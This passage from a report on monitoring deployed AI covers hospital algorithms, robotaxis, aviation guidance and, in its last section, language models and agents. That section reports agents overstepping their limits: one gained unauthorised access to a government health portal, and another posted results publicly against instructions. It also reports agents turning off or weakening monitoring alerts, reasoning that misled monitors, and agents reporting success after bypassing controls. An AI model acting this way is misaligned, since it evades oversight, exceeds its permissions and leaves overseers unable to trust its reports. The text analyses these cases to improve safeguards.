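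Incident reports cannot fill this gap. When a sepsis model fails to send an alert, staff see a patient with sepsis, which is common, and may have no reason to suspect the software. Schabacker said in November 2026 that ECRI had extended its reporting network for medical device problems to AI and had begun to receive reports. Such reports can reveal new kinds of failure but not failure rates, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

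### Whether staff can still work without the tool

A hospital that switches off an AI relies on its staff to do the work as well as they did before they had it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) raises doubts about this. It compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients.

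The drop of six percentage points is large, but with this many patients the true difference could be from about 1.5 to 10.5 points. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random to use AI or not, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. It also doesn't show whether the doctors' skills would recover with practice, or whether skills also decline with AI for sepsis alerts or mammograms. Still, the result is a good reason for hospitals to measure unaided performance before they introduce a tool and at intervals afterwards. Regular sessions without the AI would provide the data and might also help staff keep their skills.

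### What regulators ask

The FDA has answered few of the questions it has asked about monitoring. On 30 September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use. *Request For Public Comment* (2025) covers metrics, methods, data sources, what should trigger a closer look, and how clinicians' behaviour affects results. The agency was particularly interested in methods already in use at scale. The document is for discussion only and is not draft or final guidance.

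In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, which is also not guidance, on medical devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the options for monitoring, which include periodically repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for drift. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty when it authorises a device in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This could bring useful devices to patients sooner, but it would be risky if the promised monitoring did not happen or could not detect the relevant harm. The Epic model is a reason for caution, since hundreds of hospitals were using it before independent tests showed how poorly it performed.

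More definite advice may follow. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the FDA listed its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life among the documents it aims to finalise within a year. That guidance had been a draft since January 2025. The FDA also plans draft guidance on generative AI. In November, Schabacker said the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals. ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and he gave no timetable.

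In England, NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, explains how manufacturers can apply AMLAS to healthcare. Under the guidance, manufacturers should write a safety requirement for data drift and show at the deployment stage that the system meets it. When a model receives data unlike any it has processed before, it should be able to make a prediction or give a safety warning. The manufacturer and the hospital should agree in advance how they will monitor the model and who will manage changes, and have fail-safes ready. A manufacturer that claims it can monitor the model without the hospital's help should provide clear evidence. The guidance sets no metrics or thresholds, so the hospital and manufacturer have to choose their own.

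### Who should monitor, and who should pay

The manufacturer has strong reasons to do the monitoring. It understands the model, can compare results across hospitals, is usually the only party that can fix faults, and earns money from the product. But it often has no access to patients' outcomes, and it has a financial interest in finding no problems. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models scored lower in outside tests than in Epic's own reports, and that their scores varied widely.

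The hospital has the outcome data, knows when its laboratory or procedures change, and can stop using the model immediately, but it often lacks the staff to monitor it. If monitoring one model meant reviewing 140 patient records a month at 15 minutes each, it would take 35 hours a month, and a hospital with ten models would need more than two full-time reviewers. Small hospitals are the least able to afford this, and they may also differ most from the large hospitals where developers test their models.

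A fault at one site also raises the question of who has to act. According to the FDA's summary of a November 2024 advisory meeting, one question was whether a device that works well in some hospitals and poorly in others should be fully recalled. Keith Dreyer, a radiologist, suggested that the FDA consider giving responsibilities to the "deployer". A full recall would take a useful tool away from hospitals where it works, but if each hospital decides for itself, those without monitoring will keep using a tool that fails.

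Cardoso and colleagues propose building the checks into a shared platform that runs all of a hospital's AI products, because a separate monitoring system for each of the nearly 700 products then on the market would cost too much. Two of the lead authors work for deepc, which sells such a platform, but the argument about cost is sound. A platform can check images and count outputs for many products at once, but it cannot review patient records or decide whether a delay harmed someone.

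The manufacturer should pay for the logs, the software checks and the comparison between hospitals, and include the cost in the model's price. The hospital should review its own cases and have the power to stop the model. Hospitals too small to do the reviews could share a team. A hospital that cannot arrange any reviews should not rely on the model for decisions that could cause serious harm.

### A one-page plan for a sepsis alert

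The plan below is for a hospital with 2,500 admissions a month, about 100 of them with sepsis. In a local test, the model alerted staff to 300 patients a month, or about ten a day, and 60 of them had sepsis. All the values are invented, and each hospital would have to set its own.

| Check | When, and who does it | Act if | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing scores | Every 15 minutes, by software | A patient has had no valid score for an hour | The screen shows "no score" and a nurse assesses the patient |
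| Alert load | Daily, sepsis nurse | The model flags more than 20 patients in a day | The sepsis lead looks for the cause that day, and pauses the alerts if staff cannot keep up |
| Delay | Weekly, sepsis nurse | More than 10% of alerts wait over an hour for a response | The ward manager changes who receives the alerts |
| Overrides | Monthly, two doctors review 40 dismissed alerts | More than 4 of the patients needed treatment | The sepsis lead changes the training or the alert's wording |
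| Missed sepsis | Monthly, quality team reviews every sepsis case | The alert came before treatment in fewer than 45 of 100 cases | The hospital and vendor investigate within a week |
| Patient outcomes | Monthly, quality team | Sepsis deaths pass the control chart's limit, whether or not there was an alert | The sepsis lead reviews the whole process, including treatment |
| Groups, wards and laboratories | Quarterly, using the past year's cases | Sensitivity is 15 points below average in a group with at least 100 cases | The hospital changes the threshold or stops using the model for that group |

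If the model flags an average of ten patients a day, the daily count would exceed 20 by chance only about once in two years. The monthly limit for missed sepsis catches only large declines, so the quality team also keeps a CUSUM chart. For each case, the team records what treatment the patient received and when.

Any senior doctor or nurse on duty can switch off the sepsis alerts for the whole hospital. Only the sepsis lead can turn them back on, after recording the cause and the evidence that the problem is over. While the alerts are off, nurses check every patient for signs of sepsis at fixed times. Each ward practises these checks for one day every quarter, and the quality team compares the time to treatment with what it was before the hospital had the model.

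## Monitoring driverless vehicles and aviation systems

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, as nurses can when a hospital switches off a sepsis alert. The car therefore has to detect by itself when it is leaving the conditions it was built for, called its operational design domain (ODD). Koopman and Widen point out that older safety thinking often leaves this to a human operator, such as a pilot who knows to avoid extreme weather. Without a driver, they argue, the vehicle itself must block any trip from starting outside its ODD. It also needs a safe response when an unforeseen event forces it out of the ODD mid-trip.

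### Writing an ODD that a car can check

Engineers have to split the ODD into measurable attributes and specify for each, as in the fog requirement, a source, a limit, a response, and a rule for when the report is missing. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) suggests a useful starting list: area, hours, road type, maximum speed, weather and fleet size. A car can check all of these except fleet size, which the operator's dispatch system has to control.

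Part of an ODD for a city robotaxi might look like this, with all values invented for illustration:

| Attribute | Limit | Source | At the boundary | If the report is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Inside the approved map | Satellite positioning, checked against landmarks | The route planner refuses roads outside the map | The car navigates by landmarks alone and pulls over within 200 metres |
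| Road closures | No closed roads | The city's data feed and the car's cameras | The car takes another route; if it is already inside, it stops and calls for help | The car relies on its cameras and drives at 20 mph or less near roadworks |
| Grip | The car can brake at 4 m/s² or more | Wheel-slip sensors | The car slows until it can stop within its view | The car assumes a slippery road |
| Contact with staff | A reply within 10 seconds | A test message every minute | The car finishes its trip and takes no new passengers | A missing reply counts as lost contact |

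Heavy rain needs more than one check because it causes several problems that different sensors detect. It shortens the range of cameras and laser scanners, makes roads slippery, and leaves water on the road. According to the National Law Review's *New Study Finds Waymo Vehicles Crash Far Less Than Human Drivers*, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 because they slowed at flooded roads but did not stop. Floodwater had swept away one empty robotaxi. A limit on rainfall alone could miss this hazard, since a low road may still be flooded an hour after the rain stops.

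The entry for rain could therefore have four parts. US forecasters call rain heavy when it exceeds 7.6 millimetres an hour, and the other values are invented.

| Part | Source | Slow down | Leave the ODD | If the report is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | Weather radar every five minutes; windscreen sensor every second | Above 4 mm an hour | Above 7.6 mm an hour for one minute | Use the other source; if both fail, assume heavy rain |
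| Sensor range | Distance at which the laser scanner still finds mapped walls and poles | Below 100 metres | Below 60 metres | Leave the ODD |
| Grip | Wheel-slip sensors | Below 5 m/s² | Below 4 m/s² | Assume a slippery road and slow down |
| Standing water | Laser scanner and cameras; flood alerts; a list of low roads | Wet patches | Any water of unknown depth across the lane | Avoid every road on the list |

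If the car leaves the ODD under any of the first three parts, it drives slowly to the nearest safe parking place, which must not be on a low-lying road. For standing water, the car stops before reaching it and turns back.

A storm moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels 3.3 kilometres between radar updates, so radar cannot protect a car already near the storm's edge, but it can help the dispatch system stop sending cars there. The windscreen sensor reacts at once but gives no advance warning. The operator also has to plan for a storm in which the whole fleet needs parking at the same time, much as San Francisco's power cut caused the whole fleet to send requests for help.

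### What operators watch across a fleet

Contact events are the most obvious thing to count, but the total means little without a measure of severity. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Counts should therefore separate minor damage from injuries.

Traffic violations are harder to count because a car may not detect its own. Perren and colleagues examined 165 UK Highway Code rules that apply to slow automated vehicles to identify the data needed to check compliance with each one. Some checks require data on what the car did, and others also require data on its surroundings.

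The operator records where each unplanned stop happened, how long it lasted, and whether someone had to retrieve the car. It also records how often cars request remote help, how long they wait for it, and whether the advice was right. A fall in requests could mean that the cars have improved or that their software has become overconfident.

Obstruction of emergency services needs a separate count, because a car can cause it by stopping as a precaution. San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents of robotaxi interference by the time Koopman and Widen wrote in 2024. A citywide average would hide the cluster of 11 around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with some of the most frequent emergency calls in the country.

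SFCTA proposes tying permits to counts like these. An operator would pass through five stages, with limits on its fleet, area, hours and weather that loosen as it meets targets for collisions, unplanned stops, retrievals, disengagements and obstruction of first responders. An operator that did badly could drop back a stage. SFCTA had to demonstrate the scheme with made-up data because the reports companies must file do not contain enough information to run it. The thresholds are also placeholders. SFCTA distinguishes managing risk, which means limiting how many people a new system can endanger, from proving safety, which requires far more miles of driving.

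### Do driverless cars crash less than people?

The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. It compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas from 2021 to 2024.

The main difficulty was that companies had to report even tiny bumps, while people leave more than half of all crashes unreported. The team began with 1,692 federal crash records and removed duplicates, leaving 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that were not real crashes, were not on public roads or happened under manual control, which left 736 with a usable description. The three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported such a crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159,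 of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

Waymo's published mileage made it possible to calculate rates per million miles. The comparison excluded motorways for both groups because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
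| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The overall figure changes little after accounting for differences in human crash rates between areas. At the human rate for each area, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes. It had 64, which is 67% fewer. The Austin result is based on only two crashes, so it provides almost no evidence.

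The study is less informative about fatal crashes. Waymo had none, but at the human rate only about 1.1 would be expected over 50 million miles. The results for cyclists are also too uncertain to use, because only three crashes involved them.

Waymo's own comparison is newer and larger, covering 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Its crash data come from public federal reports, so others can check which crashes it counted. The human benchmark is easier to dispute. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27.

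Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, which would raise 1.27 to about 1.9. Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs. Waymo's method is sensible because city-centre driving is riskier, but it depends on a model. With the lower benchmark of 1.9, Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be 64% below the human rate instead of 90%. This is only a rough check because the time periods differ, but it suggests that Waymo's lower crash rate is much more certain than the size of the difference.

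Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, stresses how hard the data on driverless cars are to sort through. Teoh and colleagues accept that judging crashes from short, often redacted descriptions is subjective. They also note that the figures for human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so a driverless car could beat the human average and still not be safe.

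Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash injures someone. Empty cars put fewer people at risk, which is a benefit, though they also add traffic. But that part of the difference isn't evidence of how well the automated vehicles drive.

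Koopman and Widen object to relying on a net comparison at all. A fleet could prevent many ordinary crashes and still break traffic laws, obstruct ambulances or concentrate its harm in one neighbourhood. The crash-rate evidence supports a fairly strong claim about Waymo's past driving in these cities, but the other fleet counts are still needed.

### Why public reports cannot give crash rates

Companies do not have to include their mileage in US federal crash reports, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, identify this as the main obstacle to comparing fleets. They knew of no company except Waymo that had released detailed mileage. All five authors work for Waymo, so the disclosure they recommend would burden their employer less than its rivals.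 However, Teoh and colleagues independently recommend the same disclosure.

A single mileage total would not be enough either, because a fleet that moved to areas with more crashes could get safer while its crash rate rose. During early testing in San Francisco, Waymo's cars drove in areas with below-average crash rates. After the commercial launch, they spent more time in busy districts, where the expected human crash rate was over 30% above the county average. Scanlon and colleagues recommend reporting mileage by place and time, and publishing the human benchmark before the results so that nobody can choose the most flattering benchmark afterwards.

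Jang compared the types of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have, rather than how often they crash. This doesn't require mileage data, so the analysis could include every company that files federal reports. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share for automated cars as for human drivers, and single-vehicle crashes made up 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share. But these shares don't measure crash rates, so a company whose cars had ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same shares.

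The study also found that the federal data can mislead researchers. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so selecting only "none" returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Towing is also a poor measure of damage. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was, probably because companies tow any car that cannot restart its automated mode.

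Jang used a language model to sort the crash descriptions, which would save the labour that Teoh and colleagues call unsustainable as fleets grow. In 26 crashes, the contact data showed the automated car hitting the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only seven. Companies write the descriptions, and the model's output tended to follow their wording. Jang therefore used the structured contact data to determine which vehicle hit the other.

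### The school buses in Austin

In US states, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stop properly, and on 17 October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation. The news led Austin's school district to review footage from its own bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. The district found that Waymo cars had been passing its buses illegally since the first week of term in August.

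In a letter on 5 November, Waymo assured the district that software updates had dealt with the problem. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that five of the first 19 violations came after that letter. In one, a student was still crossing the road. Waymo announced another fix on 17 November, and the district recorded a 20th violation on 1 December.

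The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models due to possibly not stopping for school buses* (2025). Waymo refused. The company announced a voluntary recall on 5 December but said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered the software of 3,067 vehicles.

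The violations continued into January 2026. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, lists incidents on 12 and 14 January, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 violations by the time the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January.

The recall did not stop the violations, though it may have made them less frequent. The district recorded 14 violations in the roughly 11 weeks before Waymo's first assurance and six in the next four weeks, so the early updates had no visible effect. If the last three violations all came after 1 December, they occurred over about five and a half school weeks, in which the earlier pace would have produced seven or eight. If the rate had not changed, a count that low would occur by chance less than one time in ten. Nobody has published how many stopped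 buses the cars met, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

Waymo's crash record could not have revealed this fault, because it does not include cars that pass a bus without hitting anyone. The evidence came from a school district that happened to have cameras on its buses. Waymo should have accepted the restricted hours until tests showed that the fix worked, since the hazard was well known, the people at risk were children, and the cars could still have operated for most of the day.

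### Reporting rules for road vehicles

All the US federal crash data is collected under NHTSA's *standing general order*, in force since 2021. It requires companies to report crashes in which automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 raised the property damage threshold to a level closer to the one police forces use, so reports from before and after that date are not directly comparable. The order does not require companies to report mileage, traffic violations, unplanned stops or obstruction of emergency services. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its head, David Harkey, says the system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

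Since January 2025, California's utilities commission has required companies to report more detailed data on mileage, citations and stoppages, but the San Francisco County Transportation Authority found the public versions of the first reports heavily redacted because companies had claimed confidentiality.

European vehicle approval rules include monitoring requirements. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents that the system causes and to report critical ones to the authority that approved it. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, also requires manufacturers to report on vehicles in service. Authorities can use these reports to compare field results with the evidence they accepted at approval, but outside researchers are not guaranteed access to the data.

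The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further. It uses "careful and competent human drivers" as its safety standard, provides for continuing regulation of vehicles in use, and requires the government to monitor and report on their general performance. In 2025 the government was aiming to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, so the scheme is still unproven.

Perren and colleagues proposed such a scheme for slow driverless shuttles in 2022. A manufacturer would immediately report any collision that injures someone and any finding that invalidates the safety case. Other data would go into periodic reports, which the regulator could check for trends. A company that misled the regulator or withheld data could face prosecution. Under the rule on invalid safety cases, Waymo would have had to report the school-bus problem as soon as it confirmed that its cars were passing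 stopped buses, even without a crash.

### What EASA asks of a learned component

DO-178C, the usual standard for flight software, does not cover machine learning, as He and Schumann explain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, began filling this gap in 2021 with guidance for AI that assists a human. In 2024 it extended the guidance to AI that works in a team with a human. The guidance assumes that the model stops learning before approval.

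It covers three tasks in operation. The system should check that its inputs stay within the operational design domain (ODD) and its outputs within expected performance, and alert the crew when they do not. It should also record enough data to explain its behaviour afterwards, for routine safety monitoring and accident investigation. Finally, the company seeking approval should plan a *continuous safety assessment*, with metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods chosen in advance, to check whether design assumptions hold in service. This resembles the use of safety performance indicators (SPIs) for road vehicles.

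He and Schumann's monitor for a taxiing aircraft checks requirements for the whole system's safety and performance, the neural network's performance, the surroundings and intended use, and known types of failure. It has no ground truth about the aircraft's position, so it also uses signals from the navigation system.

One set of training images came from ordinary runs along the runway, so it did not cover aircraft entering halfway along. Engineers could collect more images or exclude such entries from the operational design domain (ODD). The second option gives the monitor a simple rule to check.

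EASA also requires a company that cannot fully show how its model learned or explain its outputs to consider extra protection to make up for the weak evidence, such as a monitor with a verified backup. But in the runway experiment, three monitors together still missed about half of the errors, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on monitoring.

None of this guidance is binding. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, which would give companies a more formal way to show compliance. Until such rules are final, a company has to agree with EASA case by case on the evidence its system needs.

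### Limiting the function or learning from use

Aviation restricts what a learned component may do before approving it. An early system might suggest a landing path to a pilot who can ignore it, and would gain more authority only when the evidence improves. There are strong reasons for this approach: one crash can kill hundreds of people, an aircraft cannot pull over, and a pilot's other instruments often provide a good alternative. However, the approach causes delay, and a system that only gives advice may reveal little about how it would perform alone.

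Robotaxi companies have gone much further in deploying their vehicles before all the hazards were known. Their best argument is that no test programme could list everything that happens on a city street, and that delay also causes deaths. Scanlon and colleagues cite 39,345 US road deaths in 2024, so a technology that prevented 1% of them would save almost 400 people a year. They also give the example of airbags, which had caused an estimated 320 deaths by 2009 but saved about 50,000 lives by 2017. Engineers improved airbags by studying their failures in real crashes.

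That argument works for hazards nobody could reasonably have predicted, but it is much weaker for school buses, flooded roads and closed construction zones, which human learners study before they get a licence. The National Law Review reports that Waymo recalled its vehicles in June 2026 after at least 13 had driven into closed freeway construction zones. Companies should have to test for familiar hazards like these before they carry passengers, and learn about unfamiliar ones with a fleet small enough to limit the harm. SFCTA's staged permits would allow this, provided regulators could see the data and were willing to send a company back a stage.

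The aviation industry could learn more from operation without taking the same risks. An airline could run a landing system in shadow mode on ordinary flights and compare the system's estimates with the path the aircraft flew. Thousands of landings would provide evidence of how the system performs with real weather, dirty cameras and unusual runways before it could influence a flight.

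## Monitoring language models and software agents

A landing system does one task, and its estimates can be checked against the path the aircraft flew. A *large language model*, which writes text in reply to text, may get a tax question, a poem to edit and a description of chest pain within a minute. Nobody can list everything people will ask, so engineers cannot write its operational design domain (ODD) as a set of ranges. Many requests have no agreed right answer, so a monitor cannot simply count errors. One model also serves many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience in 2025 at 500 million people a week. They all start from the same default personality, so a fault in it could reach everyone at once.

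The risks grow when the model is an *agent*, which acts through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. A chatbot's mistake usually does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent can delete a file before anyone has read its output.

Tests before release are also harder to interpret, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to guessing what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, not less often as most people would fear. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use, so the tests can help rank models, but they are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave after release.

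### Limits on uses, tools, data and actions

A deployer can still write limits by stating what the system is for, which tools it has, which data it can reach and what it may do. The table gives invented limits for an assistant that answers patients' questions and manages appointments at a clinic.

| | Allowed | Only if staff approve | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Opening hours, preparing for a visit, information from approved leaflets | Explaining a test result | Diagnosing, changing a dose |
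| Tools | Clinic calendar, leaflet library | Text messages to patients | Web browsing, running code |
| Data | The patient's own appointments | The patient's test results | Other patients' records |
| Actions | Booking or moving a routine visit | Cancelling a specialist visit | Deleting a record |

Limits on a model's tools, data and actions are much easier to enforce than limits on its uses. Ordinary software can refuse access to other patients' records whatever the model writes. Judging whether a reply amounts to a diagnosis takes a classifier or a person, and both make mistakes. A deployer should therefore rely as far as possible on limits that ordinary software can enforce.

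An agent can also take a harmful action while doing a harmless task, and a check on the task alone would miss it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### Classifiers, and why most of their alarms are false

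The first layer of monitoring is usually a classifier that scores each message and each reply, and can block a reply before the user sees it. Even a good classifier raises mostly false alarms, because harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million exchanges, the counts would be:

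| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

About 1 alarm in 106 is true. If the system blocked every flagged reply, it would refuse 9,999 ordinary requests to stop 95 harmful ones. If staff instead reviewed each alarm for five minutes, they would need about 841 hours.

On a test set in which half the examples are harmful, 99% of the same classifier's alarms would be right, and a vendor could honestly report that far more flattering figure. A buyer should therefore ask what share of harmless exchanges the classifier flags, and apply that rate to their own traffic.

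A slower second check can make the workload manageable. Suppose it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones. Staff would then see about 286 alarms, of which 86 are true, and could review them in 24 hours. But about 14 harmful exchanges would get through instead of 5. The calculation assumes that the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

OpenAI monitors its internal agents in a similar way. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers followed by a human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first layer uses *activation probes*, small classifiers that read the model's internal values, much as the box method did for the runway detector. A second model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent reconstructs any suspicious case.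 For sensitive work, a final automated layer compares the agent's transcript with network records, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains. For the most closely watched training runs and all internal coding work, OpenAI skips the probes and starts with the reviewing model.

OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear. This is a weak way to find rare misses. In the example above, it would pick up one miss in every four million exchanges. It is more useful for discovering that a classifier is much worse than its developers believe. If the classifier caught only half of the harmful exchanges, the sample would pick up two or three misses in every million exchanges.

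### Reviewing whole conversations and action sequences

A classifier that scores one message at a time can miss harm that builds up over many messages. Checking an agent's work one step at a time has the same problem when the agent works for hours, because each step may look acceptable even if the result is not.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some employees access and found unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. In one case, the model posted results on a public site, as the task instructions required, although OpenAI had told it to post them only to Slack, the company's messaging service.

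OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. By July 2026, OpenAI had restored limited internal access.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low-severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every program the model had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out. That severity rating seems too low, since the command could have succeeded on a slightly faster computer.

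Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, calls repeatedly patching the latest problem "sitting on a time bomb". This objection is serious because, if developers fix only what they notice, the remaining failures will increasingly be ones their monitors cannot detect. OpenAI was still right to pause and to learn from each failure, but developers can learn little about new kinds of failure by replaying known ones.

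An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about an incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. Human reviewers may be misled in the same way. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) describes an analysis in which researchers at Oxford and SaferAI warn that people reviewing an agent's code first read the agent's own account of what it did and why.

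The reasoning is still valuable because it sometimes includes a plan that the actions alone would not reveal. It is sensible to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. The agent's closing report is not reliable evidence that all went well. Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent may bypass a control and then report that the task went fine.

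### Human samples and user reports

Reviewers should also read a random sample of conversations, including ones that no classifier flagged. This works well for common faults. If 3% of replies encourage a bad plan, 200 random conversations with one reply each would contain about six such replies. But for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 exchanges, reviewers would have to read 10,000 to expect one case. Reviewers also need written criteria, and two of them should read some of the same conversations to check that they agree.

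User reports are easy to collect and can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. But people rarely complain about answers that please them, so reports can miss faults like the one in OpenAI's notorious ChatGPT update, which made the model's answers too agreeable.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured flattery. In an *A/B test*, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their responses with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly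 off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also relied partly on those ratings, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault they had helped to create.

OpenAI watched early use for two days after the release. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was quick, and it was possible only because the previous version was still available.

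The company then added tests for flattery to its launch process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or poor personality even when the numbers looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and said it would announce even subtle changes. The power to block a launch matters most, because testers had already noticed a problem and their warning had no effect. A fixed rule would strengthen that power. For example, if two of five testers separately record the same unease, the launch could wait until someone has written a test for it.

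### What an agent may do without approval

The last layer limits the damage when the others fail. A deployer can sort actions by how easy they are to undo. An agent might read a calendar freely and move a routine appointment if it records the change, but wait for a person's approval before it sends money, contacts an outsider or deletes anything.

People pay less attention to approval requests when there are too many, as hospital staff do with alerts, so a deployer has to keep requests few enough for people to consider each one. If an agent often requests approval for the same safe action, that is a reason to permit the action without approval. The person reviewing a request should see what the action will change as well as the agent's explanation.

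The agent also needs an account that cannot change its own permissions or its monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened and turned off alerts in an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

Finally, somebody must be able to stop the agent. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers looked at what leading developers had published and found no named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model. The companies may have assigned that power privately. A deployer should write down who holds it, and name a deputy for nights and weekends.

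### How quickly developers noticed in 2026

Most of the agent incidents disclosed in 2026 happened during companies' own tests or training. They are still the best evidence of how long it takes anyone to notice that an agent has exceeded its limits, and of what happens next.

The Medicare case moved slowly at almost every stage. The agent gained access on 18 June and OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The access came early on 19 June in Australian time, making the gap closer to 83 days.

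Documents released in November, and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show how long OpenAI took to find and report the breach. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of old agent runs. Finding the breach had therefore taken up to 54 days, and reporting it took at least another 29. OpenAI emailed the report to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff read it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

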